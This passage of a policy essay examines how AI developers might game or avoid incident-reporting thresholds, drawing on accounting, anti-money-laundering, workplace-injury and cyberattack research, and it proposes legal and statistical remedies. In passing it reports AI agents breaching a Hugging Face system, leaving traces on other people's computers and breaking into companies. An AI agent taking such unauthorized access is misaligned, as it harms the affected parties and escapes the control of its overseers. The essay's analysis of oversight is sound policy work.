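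Other findings are milder. Acito and colleagues studied 108 explanations that managers gave the SEC and found only limited evidence of deliberate manipulation. The managers usually stated the embarrassing percentages openly, but they knew that a regulator would read what they wrote. The study also found no case in which the SEC challenged a claim that a year's earnings were abnormally low, even though some of those claims were suspect. In *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper found that managers' decisions not to make corrections proposed by auditors were linked to earnings targets and to material misstatements.

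All of this is consistent with most managers judging honestly and some judging dishonestly when their own money depends on the answer. An AI company would create the same temptation if it cut its safety executives' bonuses for every reportable incident.

Research on corrections also misses the errors that nobody corrected. *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting* (Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins, 2019) found that nearly nine in ten companies that appeared to have materially backdated share options, giving them a false earlier date, never restated their accounts.

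### Reading a histogram

One advantage of numerical thresholds is that gaming may show up in the statistics as bunching, an excess of cases just below the threshold with a gap just above it. To measure bunching, an analyst sorts incidents by size, fits a smooth curve to those well away from the threshold, and uses the curve to estimate how many should fall near the threshold. The analyst then compares this estimate with the actual count.

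Suppose companies must report losses above $1 million, and a regulator can see their full internal records, including the incidents they did not report. (The figures are invented.)

| Loss | Expected from the curve | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000–700,000 | 100 | 101 | +1 |
| $700,000–800,000 | 90 | 89 | −1 |
| $800,000–900,000 | 81 | 80 | −1 |
| $900,000–1 million | 73 | 98 | +25 |
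| $1–1.1 million | 66 | 42 | −24 |
| $1.1–1.2 million | 59 | 58 | −1 |
| $1.2–1.3 million | 53 | 54 | +1 |
| $1.3–1.4 million | 48 | 47 | −1 |

There are 25 more incidents than expected just below the threshold and 24 fewer than expected just above it. Companies most likely understated about 24 losses to get them under $1 million, more than a third of the losses that belonged just above the threshold. If the 24 were missing and there was no excess below, companies would more likely have left them out of the records.

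The analyst has to leave the two middle rows out when fitting the curve. A cruder method estimates each row as the average of its neighbours, which gives (80 + 42) / 2 = 61 for the row just below the threshold. This overstates the excess, at 37, because one of the neighbours has lost cases.

Chance alone is unlikely to produce this pattern. When the expected count is 73, the actual count will usually be within about 17 of it, and this one is 25 away. With a tenth as many incidents, the regulator would expect about seven in that row and find ten, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Bunching tests therefore need hundreds of incidents. They may work for outages and small financial losses, but never for California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

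A gap can also have innocent causes:

- People round their estimates. If the law covers losses of "more than $1 million", everyone who writes down "about $1 million" falls just under it.
- Another rule may use the same number, such as an insurance policy that pays only for losses above $1 million.
- Companies may really have reduced the harm. If outages of more than two hours are reportable, engineers may hurry to restore the service in 1 hour 55 minutes, which is a benefit of the rule.
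- The true distribution may be steep. Yim used simulations to show that a sharp but continuous rise can look like a break when a researcher sorts the cases into bins.

### The missing small losses

Researchers have argued for nearly thirty years over one such gap in companies' reported earnings. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that unusually few companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. Companies want to report a profit, and Burgstahler and Dichev concluded that managers were adjusting earnings to turn small losses into profits.

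Critics replied that the researchers' methods could create such a kink. To compare large and small companies, researchers usually divide earnings by a measure of company size, such as share price. Suppose one company earns 1 cent a share and its shares trade at $20, while another loses 1 cent a share. Investors pay less for companies that lose money, so the second company's shares trade at $2. Dividing gives a profit of 0.0005 and a loss of −0.005, which is ten times as far from zero. Small losses therefore become scarce near zero even if no company has manipulated its accounts.

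One way to settle the argument is to check whether the kink changes when enforcement tightens. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that it vanished soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on audits and company accounts, and that it did not come back. If the method of calculation had created the kink, a new law should not have removed it. In Europe, where a 2006 directive made somewhat similar reforms, Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024) found that the kink remained.

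The date of the American change is open to dispute. *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity* (2022) points out that many internet companies joined the stock market around 2000 with no revenue and very high share prices. Their losses were tiny relative to those prices, so they filled the gap just below zero without any change in how honestly companies reported. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) finds that the kink persisted in quarterly earnings after the 2002 law. American companies must have their annual accounts audited but not their quarterly ones, so this finding supports the view that managers cause at least part of the kink.

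*Reexamination of earnings management before and after SOX* (Kerstein and Rai, 2018) found that the kink in quarterly earnings shrank significantly in 2000, just after the SEC's staff issued SAB 99 and a companion bulletin. It found only mixed evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 reduced the kink further. The wave of new internet listings may have distorted the figures for 2000 as well. But the paper also found that fewer companies took large fourth-quarter write-offs that turned a year's profit into a loss, which new listings would not obviously cause.

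The bulletin probably changed behaviour, but it did not end the use of discretion. Thompson's dissertation suggests that guidance can also have the opposite effect. After a 2008 SEC report encouraged companies to use more judgement about materiality, they became more likely to choose a revision over a formal restatement.

### Cash, patients and trains

The best-known case of gaming a reporting threshold involves cash. American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government, so people who want to avoid the report split their money into smaller sums, which lawyers call structuring. This has been a crime since 1986, even if the money was obtained legally.

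*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows how the wording of a rule against evading reports can decide a case. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000. When he learned that a large cash payment would lead to a report, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he knew it was illegal to split up transactions to avoid a report. Congress removed that requirement within months, but prosecutors must still show that a person knew about the reports and meant to avoid them.

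The law also penalized people who were not hiding a crime. Some shopkeepers kept their deposits below $10,000 because their insurance covered no more cash than that, and the tax authority seized their accounts. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money that came from illegal sources or had been structured to hide another crime. An AI law could likewise forbid companies to split or relabel incidents to avoid reporting them, but regulators should investigate before treating such a pattern as evasion.

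American health-privacy rules require a hospital to report a data breach within 60 days if it affects 500 or more patients, and the breach goes on a public list. The hospital can report smaller breaches once a year. A hospital that counts 510 patients has a reason to recount in the hope of getting below 500. But hospitals that don't know the number often enter 500 or 501 as a placeholder, so a cluster of reports around 500 can come from missing information as well as from gaming.

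Railroads must report accidents that cause more than a set amount of damage, about $12,000 in 2024. The rules count damage to trains, track and signals, including labour, but not the cost of clearing the wreck. Such a list leaves an accountant less room to choose which costs to include. Because the regulator adjusts the threshold in most years, an analyst with the railroads' own repair records could check whether a cluster of accidents just below the threshold moves with it. A cluster caused by rounding or insurance limits would not follow the regulator's adjustments.

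The threshold for damage from gas pipelines made a bigger jump in 2021, from $50,000 to $122,000, which would allow a sharper version of the same test. But a bunching test requires data on cases both above and below the threshold, and in all these schemes the public mainly sees the cases above it.

### What an AI company could do, and how a law could respond

Companies can most easily adjust the size of the loss. The lost invoices were worth $1.2 million at face value, but if the clients reconstruct two thirds of them from old emails, the loss falls to $400,000. A law can settle this by fixing the measure, for example as the loss on the day of discovery, before subtracting any refunds, insurance or recovered data. It can also require a report when the top of a reasonable range crosses the threshold, so that a company which thinks the loss is between $0.7 million and $1.3 million cannot avoid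 reporting by entering $0.9 million. These rules will produce some reports about losses that turn out to be small. They also make the law longer, because injuries, outages and stolen data each need their own measure.

A company can split one incident into 40 without making a false statement. The main remedy is an aggregation rule, which requires the company to trace which incidents share a cause. A ban on deliberate splitting, like the ban on structuring, would deter it slightly more, but a company that has always opened one ticket per client would have an innocent explanation.

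Companies can easily dispute what caused an incident. A bookkeeping company can blame the clerk who approved the AI's action, and a chatbot's developer can blame a user's earlier illness. The EU's test for high-risk systems, a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, helps, but the company still judges what is reasonable. NHTSA's 30-second rule removes most of that judgement. A crash can count if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system handed control back to the driver one second before impact. A similar rule for AI agents might cover any loss of data in an account where an agent had made changes within the previous day. Some of those losses would have nothing to do with the agent, but the developer would still have to report them and state that they were unrelated.

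Tests offer a wider loophole, since California's deception category exempts evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour and the EU's duty may not cover unreleased models. A developer could describe ordinary internal use as an evaluation, or write a test plan so broad that it is "designed to elicit" anything the model does. Drafters could exempt behaviour only if a dated test plan named it before the run and its effects stayed inside the test environment. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have used the exemption for the Hugging Face breach. But researchers often learn most from tests they improvise, and they would have to either write plans first or report more unexpected behaviour. Letting them record the plan in a sentence or two would reduce the burden.

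Deadlines raise the question of when a company "became aware" of an incident. An engineer may notice something odd on Monday, a manager may hear of it on Thursday, and the legal department may declare the company aware three weeks later. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the posts on the German wiki for weeks before outsiders published them. The American health-privacy rules handle this well by treating a breach as discovered once any member of a hospital's workforce knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under the same rule, AI developers would need to train far more people to recognise an incident. They would also send more early notices that they later withdraw, so a law with a strict starting point for its deadline should make withdrawal easy.

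The hardest tactic to prevent is choosing not to investigate. Suppose a developer sees a strange pattern in its logs. An investigation would cost $50,000 and has a 20% chance of revealing a reportable incident, which would cost the company $2 million in lost business and legal fees. The expected cost of investigating is $50,000 + 0.2 × $2 million = $450,000. If the regulator finds one hidden incident in 20, a company that doesn't investigate has a 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% chance of having a reportable incident that the regulator finds. The fine would have to exceed $450,000 ÷ 0.01 = $45 million for investigating to be cheaper.

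A separate duty to investigate works better than a huge fine, because the regulator can check it without finding the hidden incident. The law could list signals that a developer must follow up within a set number of days, such as disabled monitoring or a complaint from an outside company about an agent's behaviour. It could also require developers to keep the relevant logs, and put the burden of proof on a company that didn't investigate. The health-privacy rules similarly require a hospital to treat any improper use or disclosure of patients' data as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised. These duties cost money even when nothing is wrong. Keeping logs longer also means keeping users' private conversations longer, and the theft of those conversations would harm users.

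### Data that would expose gaming

Most of the useful evidence would come from records that companies do not submit today. Developers should keep every dated version of their estimate for each incident and let the regulator inspect them. Honest corrections near the threshold should go both ways. Suppose 13 estimates crossed the threshold after the first version, 11 of them downwards and two upwards. If both directions were equally likely, 11 or more of the 13 would cross downwards only about 1% of the time. Loss estimates may also fall for legitimate reasons, such as clients recovering their data, so the regulator should check whether estimates far above the threshold fall just as often.

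The regulator could detect delay from the dates in a developer's incident log. For every incident, the log should show when the first alert went off, when a person first read it, when the company considered itself aware, and when it reported. A developer whose staff read alerts within an hour but which takes 20 days to consider itself aware would need to explain the gap. The regulator could also track how many serious incidents outsiders revealed before the developer had logged them.

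Thompson's comparison of pay contracts suggests a test for qualitative thresholds. A regulator could check whether a developer calls more of its incidents insignificant in the weeks before it releases a model or sells shares. Outside reviewers would classify a sample of the same incidents without knowing the dates or the developer's decisions. If they found the incidents just as serious in those weeks as at other times, the developer's incentives would be the more likely explanation for any increase in incidents it called insignificant.

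None of this helps with incidents that a company never noticed or never recorded. To test for this, a regulator could stage harmless incidents, such as having a test agent try to access a server it has no permission to use. The developer's senior management would agree to this in advance, but its monitoring staff would not be told. If the regulator staged 20 incidents, a developer that logged and reported only three would have poor monitoring, while one that logged 18 but reported three would be hiding something.

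## Why companies stay silent about incidents they should report

Telling the authority about a real incident can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and an investigation. A company that stays silent avoids all three if nobody else ever learns of the incident. A developer that logs 18 staged incidents and reports three of them may have weighed these consequences.

### The price of silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, turned this choice into a simple model. Anyone who reports a harmful act pays a penalty *r*. Anyone who keeps quiet has a chance *d* of being found out and then pays a heavier penalty *s*. A person who cares only about the expected cost will report if

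*r* ≤ *d* × *s*

The rule also covers accidents, because a company faces the same choice once the harm has happened. Kaplow and Shavell had fines in mind, but a company can also include lawsuits and lost business in *r* and *s*.

Suppose an AI developer discovers that its agents have leaked customers' files. Disclosing the leak would cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost contracts. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the leak comes out anyway, which would cost it the same $50 million plus a $1 million fine for not reporting. Silence costs 0.2 × $51 million = $10.2 million on average, almost $40 million less than reporting. The fine accounts for only $200,000 of that $10.2 million. It would have to exceed $200 million to make reporting cheaper than silence, since 0.2 × ($50 million + $200 million) = $50 million.

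The fine needed falls quickly as detection improves:

| Chance that the leak comes out anyway | Fine needed before reporting pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | $950 million |
| 20% | $200 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million |
| 98% | About $1 million |

These figures assume that, apart from the fine, exposure costs the developer no more than disclosure would have. But customers and juries may punish a cover-up more harshly than an incident the developer disclosed. If exposure after silence cost $250 million instead of $50 million, the developer would have no financial reason to stay silent, even without a fine.

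### Fines in the AI laws

The American state laws set fines far below $200 million. In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

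Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York similarly cut its maximum penalties for developers by nine tenths. A first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois has the same two limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even New York's original $30 million maximum would have raised the expected cost of silence in the example to only $16 million.

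The California and New York penalties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses do not mention them.

A fine that grows with the company could be large enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the penalties in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed. The bill would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power behind a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A first fine could have reached $200 million for a model whose computing cost $2 billion. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover reaches $200 million once a company's turnover is about $6.7 billion. Among these jurisdictions, therefore, only the EU has a fine that could change the decision in the example by itself, and only if the Commission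 imposed something near the maximum.

### Measuring what nobody reported

A regulator cannot tell from its own files how many incidents are missing. Researchers need a second record of the same events that does not depend on the company's decision to report.

Workplace injuries offer the best comparison because the reporting threshold is very clear. Since 2015, American employers have had to tell OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, within 24 hours when a worker loses a limb or an eye or is admitted to hospital because of an accident at work. Employers reported 23,282 such injuries in the first 28 months. *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018), an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, cites an estimate that employers failed to report half or more of the injuries they should have. In Massachusetts, health officials used insurance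 claims to find 120 of the most serious amputations, of which employers had reported 38.

*Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) made a larger comparison in Michigan, where all 134 hospitals send the state their records of work injuries. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman matched these records with employers' reports by the worker's name, the company, the date and the type of injury. For 2016 to 2018, they found 2,887 hospitalised workers in at least one source. Employers had reported 1,260 of them, or 43.6%.

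The true share is probably lower, because this count leaves out workers who appear in neither source. A standard correction uses the overlap between the sources to estimate the number missing. Employers had reported 611 of the 2,238 workers the hospitals listed, or 27%. If the two sources are independent, employers reported about 27% of all cases, and the real total was about 4,600. But the sources may not be independent. A careful employer might both report an injury and make sure the hospital records it as work-related, which would make the real total higher and the reported share lower.

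Ignorance explains some of this. According to the evaluation behind the federal estimate, many small and medium-sized employers did not know about the rule, while others decided they would lose little by not reporting. In Michigan, companies with at least 250 employees complied significantly more often than smaller ones. A frontier developer has lawyers who know the law, so the Michigan rate is a poor forecast for AI. But it does show that a clear threshold is not enough to produce reports.

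Some medical device manufacturers show a different failure, which is reporting late. American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days of learning of them. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report, for 4.43 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to BMJ Group's summary, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% arrived on time, 4.5% were up to five months late, and 9.1% arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

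About 16% of reports with usable dates were late, including 1,004 about deaths. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. The method misses events that manufacturers never reported, and it relies on dates they supplied, so a manufacturer could hide a delay by entering a later date.

### Cyberattacks that companies hid from investors

The evidence closest to AI incidents concerns cyberattacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, collected 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They sorted the attacks by who revealed them:

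- In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time.
- In 47 cases the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider discovered the attack.
- In 86 cases the company maintained, once the attack was known, that it was immaterial. In 30 of these it simply ignored the news, which the study treats as the same claim.

Share prices fell by an average of 3.56% in the month after news of an attack that the company had hidden, compared with 0.72% when the company had disclosed it. The hidden attacks also scored somewhat higher on an index based on the type and number of stolen records, at 4.9 out of 10 against 4.3, though that difference could be due to chance. The companies appear to have disclosed their milder attacks and hidden the worse ones.

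Amir and colleagues estimated how suspicious investors must be before a manager discloses an attack. In their model, investors who hear nothing mark a company's shares down slightly because the company might be hiding an attack. A manager discloses any attack that would cost less than this markdown. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss that managers will admit, that largest loss is twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44% of the company's share value. A hidden attack costs 3.56% on average, so investors would mark the shares down by 1.44% only if they thought there was a 40% chance of one (1.44 ÷ 3.56).

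The 40% figure depends on assuming an even spread and on treating the hidden attacks that outsiders found as typical of those nobody found. Large thefts are probably easier to discover, because the stolen card numbers get used. The study is good evidence that companies hide serious attacks, but it doesn't establish how many.

The paper's share-price data also help show whether cover-ups cost companies more than disclosure. Prices fell about five times as much after a hidden attack as after a disclosed one. At that ratio, a company loses less on average by disclosing if a hidden attack has more than a 20% chance of exposure. However, concealment cannot explain the whole gap, because the hidden attacks seem to have been worse to begin with, and the managers who hid them evidently expected to gain by it.

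Companies that hid attacks had fewer stock analysts watching them (9.9 on average, against 14.1) and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Both findings fit the model, since a company with fewer people watching is less likely to be found out.

### How the threshold affects silence

A vague threshold lets a company defend its silence. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that the reason companies most often give for not disclosing a cyberattack is that it was immaterial, but suggests the real reason is probably fear of lawsuits. The defence is often fair, since the 86 attacks that companies called immaterial scored only 3.1 on the severity index.

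In the model, vagueness lowers the expected fine. Suppose an EU developer faces a $300 million fine for its silence about the leaked files, but there is only a 50% chance that a court would agree the leak was "serious". If the leak comes out, the expected fine is $150 million. That is less than the $200 million needed to deter silence, so the developer is again better off financially if it doesn't report.

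A later study by Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) suggests that clear reporting duties change behaviour. Managers were inclined to trade on news of cyberattacks they had withheld when disclosure was more at their discretion, but were less likely to trade before disclosing when state law plainly required companies to report attacks.

If the threshold is high, companies that stay silent are usually breaking no law. California's legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, and state officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. OpenAI could have said nothing to California about it without risking even the $1 million fine. Penalties for silence and protections or rewards for reporting have no effect on incidents the law does not cover.

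A threshold that depends on the results of an investigation gives companies a reason not to investigate. New York's law partly addresses this. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the law's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer therefore cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion, but it can still avoid learning the facts. The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Companies that sign it must monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents and give users and other outsiders a way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute.

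### Who revealed the incidents of 2026

Outsiders made the two best-known incidents of 2026 public. Hugging Face and the researchers who studied the German wiki both published before OpenAI did. The agents had left traces on other people's computers, where OpenAI could not control who saw them.

Other disclosures fit the model less well. Anthropic itself told the State Department about the visa applications. Several of the incidents that OpenAI published in September had never left its own systems, so the chance of discovery must have been small. A company that cared only about the expected cost would seemingly have had no reason to mention them.

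The companies risked little by admitting these incidents, however, because nobody was hurt. OpenAI also published its list just after the wiki scandal, when regulators and reporters already suspected there was more to find. Amir and colleagues found that companies hit by cyberattacks likewise disclosed the mild ones and those that investors were likely to suspect. The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures, but the disclosures are weak evidence of how either company would treat an incident that could cost it $50 million.

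### Making a report cheaper

Kaplow and Shavell propose a lower penalty for violators who report themselves. Suppose a developer breaks a safety rule that carries a $100 million fine, and regulators catch 20% of violations. The expected penalty is $20 million. If a developer that reports itself pays $20 million, breaking the rule is no more attractive than before, and the regulator has to investigate only those who did not report. They prove that such a discount can always match the effects of a scheme without self-reporting while costing less to enforce.

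The discount on fines for self-reporting should not disappear when the reporting deadline passes. A developer that is a month late and faces the full fine for coming forward has a strong incentive never to report. Its penalty can rise with each week of delay, as long as it stays below the expected cost of staying silent.

This remedy is limited for AI incidents because regulators control only a small part of the cost of reporting. In the earlier example, the developer feared $50 million in lawsuits and lost contracts, which no regulator can discount. Keeping reports confidential can reduce those losses, and California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

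If the report is kept secret, the leak still has a 20% chance of coming out through other people, which would cost the developer $50 million whether or not it reported. Silence adds only a 20% chance of the $1 million fine, an expected cost of $200,000. Leaving aside the small cost of filing, the developer gains by reporting if the report raises the chance of exposure by less than 0.4 percentage points (0.004 × $50 million = $200,000). With a $50 million fine, it could accept an increase of up to 20 points. Confidentiality can make quite small fines effective, but smaller fines require tighter secrecy.

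Neither state keeps reports that confidential. California may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue developers. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident.

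Confidentiality also means that customers and other developers learn less. California will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year from 2027. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so readers may guess which company a detailed account describes. The state will therefore have to choose between useful detail and real anonymity.

### Safe harbours and the charge that they protect wrongdoers

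A safe harbour is a promise not to punish somebody who reports in a particular way. The best-known one is in American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of its rules if the pilot or other worker reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

NASA has received two million reports, which shows that people will use such a scheme. The share of incidents reported can't be worked out from that total because there is no second record to compare it with, as there is for injuries in Michigan. The scheme also protects individual workers, who mainly fear losing their licences, whereas waiving a fine does not help a company that fears losing customers.

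Critics object that safe harbours let wrongdoers escape. The concern has a basis in practice. Angelucci and Han note that schemes for companies that report their own crimes often protect the employees involved as well. If an AI developer could release a model carelessly, report the damage and owe nothing, it would have less reason to be careful.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the objection is right about full immunity for violations that regulators could otherwise have punished, but not about a discount of the right size. In the example of the $100 million fine, a company that expected to pay $20 million is no better off if it pays the same amount for a violation it reports. If it pays nothing when it reports, the expected fine for breaking the rule falls to zero. Setting the right discount requires a reasonable estimate of how many violations regulators catch, which no AI regulator has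 yet.

A narrower safe harbour avoids most of the difficulty. The law could waive penalties only for honest mistakes, as in aviation. It could also bar plaintiffs from using the report itself in court, but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Victims could still sue, and a company could not make evidence inadmissible by putting it in a report. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours before adopting them widely, which is sensible because nobody has measured their effect on AI companies.

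### Making silence riskier

Larger fines deter only companies that expect to pay them. OSHA raised its standard penalty for not reporting a severe injury from $1,000 to $5,000 in 2016. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General then checked 21 cases that employers reported two to 47 days after the incident, and found 17 in which OSHA should have imposed a penalty but did not. In Michigan, which runs its own programme, reporting compliance went from 42% in 2016 to 45% in 2018, a change that could be due to chance. Fines large enough to deter companies would also encourage developers to report trivial events to avoid being fined.

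Enforcement should be easier when there are few companies to watch. According to MedTech Dive, Everhart and colleagues recommend more active enforcement by the FDA because three manufacturers filed most of the late device reports. An AI regulator overseeing a dozen developers could likewise follow up on every late report.

Employees can reveal what a company has hidden. If 12 people know about the leaked files and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). At that level of detection, the fine needed in the example falls from $200 million to about $59 million. The real chance may be lower because colleagues influence one another, and fear lowers it further. When OSHA studied why injuries went unrecorded, interviews with workers identified fear of reprisal as one of the most important causes.

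California's AI law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of a violation of the law's disclosure rules, or of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Late amendments removed contractors from the protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. An older state law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law.

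The reporting threshold also limits whistleblower protections. An engineer who reveals that a developer concealed a critical safety incident is reporting a violation. If the incident fell below the threshold, there was no violation to report, so to be protected the engineer has to argue that the incident showed a catastrophic danger. Lowering the threshold would protect more whistleblowers without amending the whistleblower law.

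The evidence is strongest for using outside records. Michigan's hospitals identified 1,627 injured workers whom employers had not reported. Finding these cases was useful, since inspectors who visited 465 workplaces where somebody had been hospitalised, some reported by employers and others by hospitals, found that 53% of the employers had still not fixed the hazard. Some states also compare insurance claims with employers' reports and issue citations for missing reports, according to the National Law Review. Outside records let the regulator learn of an injury even when the employer doesn't report it. This evidence doesn't prove that employers report more once they know that hospitals do, and Michigan's nearly flat compliance rate gives little sign of it.

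No AI regulator has a source as complete as the hospitals' records. The nearest equivalents are the companies that AI agents break into, the cloud providers that host the agents, and the banks or hospitals that use a model and see it fail. Lawmakers could require these businesses to report serious AI incidents. California, New York and Illinois will accept reports from the public, but California's office has to review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's. A breached company also has to know whose agent broke in, which is often hard to establish.

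Only the developer has a record of incidents inside its own systems, so finding them requires access to its records. Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, and an auditor who could read the incident logs might compare them with the reports. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53. If audits raised the chance of discovery in the example from 20% to 80%, the fine needed would fall to $12.5 million, still more than four times the most that Illinois can impose for a repeated violation.

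## How to count many small incidents

An auditor who compares a developer's incident log with its reports may find hundreds of incidents that the developer legally left unreported. Suppose a fault makes an insurer's claims-settling AI agent pay 40 claims twice over five months. Each double payment costs the insurer €20,000, and the law requires a report only for an incident that costs more than €100,000. The insurer loses €800,000, eight times the threshold, but none of the incidents has to be reported.

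The insurer suffered 40 losses on 40 different days, which is different from splitting one event into 40 tickets to avoid a report. Under a law that counts only the damage from "a single incident", as the American state laws do for catastrophic risk, the insurer might never have to add up those losses.

### Ten incidents, judged singly and together

The stress test by Gomez and colleagues shows how much can depend on adding incidents together. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and took each of ten incidents through them in order:

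1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is the field outside the rules, as military uses often are?
3. Is it an event that needs an immediate alert, such as the theft of model weights?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents in a set period? If so, assess them all as one.
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, at Level 4 or 5 on the five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
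7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Five incidents qualified for escalation, two qualified for a milder alert, and three didn't qualify for any international response. One of the five, a state-backed group's use of Claude for cyber-espionage, qualified by itself. The other four relied at least partly on the fourth criterion: two Russian propaganda campaigns, the sexualised images that users made with Grok, and the mental health crises among chatbot users. The researchers picked the cases, so four in five is not an estimate of how often patterns matter.

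Judging cases one at a time also makes it hard to establish the cause. Nobody can tell whether a particular user would have become delusional without the chatbot. A regulator has a better chance of answering the question for a whole population, by checking whether such crises rise faster among users than among similar people who don't use chatbots.

### Harm without a beginning or an end

The insurer's double payments are discrete events, each with a date and an amount, and they stop when an engineer repairs the fault. By contrast, Gomez and colleagues call psychological harm from chatbots a standing condition, meaning a continuing, mostly low-severity harm across a large population. It has no clear start and no single incident to isolate. It is also not a hazard in the OECD's sense, because the harm is already happening.

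OpenAI estimates that 500,000 users a week show signs of a possible crisis. Gomez and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe "disempowerment potential", which roughly means a risk that the user would lose touch with reality or act against their own values. The share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

Thresholds for single incidents don't suit ongoing problems. If the law covers an ongoing problem, the developer has to report the same thing every week, and officials soon stop reading the reports. If it doesn't, the authority may hear nothing about a harm that affects hundreds of thousands of people.

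Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from finance. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud, so they track the losses and escalate when these exceed a set tolerance. Similarly, an AI developer would report abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm, rather than its mere existence. This requires agreeing on categories of harm, then measuring them continuously, and then setting the tolerances. OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed on categories. Theirs overlap but differ, so nobody can add their figures together or use them to decide which chatbot is safer.

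### How accountants add up small errors

Accountants face a similar problem, because ten immaterial errors can add up to a material one. SAB 99, a 1999 bulletin from SEC staff, tells companies to consider misstatements both separately and together. It also bars them from treating a material error as immaterial because opposite errors offset it. Suppose a company overstates both its sales and its costs by $8 million. Its profit is correct, but investors also read the sales figure, which is wrong.

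The same principle of not offsetting errors against each other suits AI incidents. A credit-scoring system that wrongly rejects 300 people and wrongly accepts 300 others has made 600 mistakes, even though its approval rate looks normal. DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, similarly requires firms to count their losses without subtracting what they recover. An insurer that paid customers twice could not get below a threshold by persuading them to return the second payment.

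Errors can also build up over time. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (SAB 108, 2006) gives the example of a company that overstates a debt by another $20 each year for five years. Its expenses are $20 too high each year, and the debt is $100 too high at the end. Companies had two ways to measure such an error. The "rollover" method counts only the $20 that arose in the current year, while the "iron curtain" method counts the full $100 that has accumulated in the accounts.

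Suppose an error becomes material at $50 (an invented figure):

| Year | Rollover: this year's error | Iron curtain: accumulated error | Material under either? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 | No |
| 2 | $20 | $40 | No |
| 3 | $20 | $60 | Yes |
| 4 | $20 | $80 | Yes |
| 5 | $20 | $100 | Yes |

A company that used only the rollover method would never have to correct the debt. The SEC's staff knew of companies that had let errors grow until correcting them would have distorted the year's profit. Some of these companies then proposed to leave the errors in their accounts forever.

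The iron curtain method has the opposite weakness. If the company removes the whole $100 in year 5, no error is left at the end of the year, so the method shows nothing wrong. But only $20 of the correction belongs to year 5, so that year's expenses are $80 too low.

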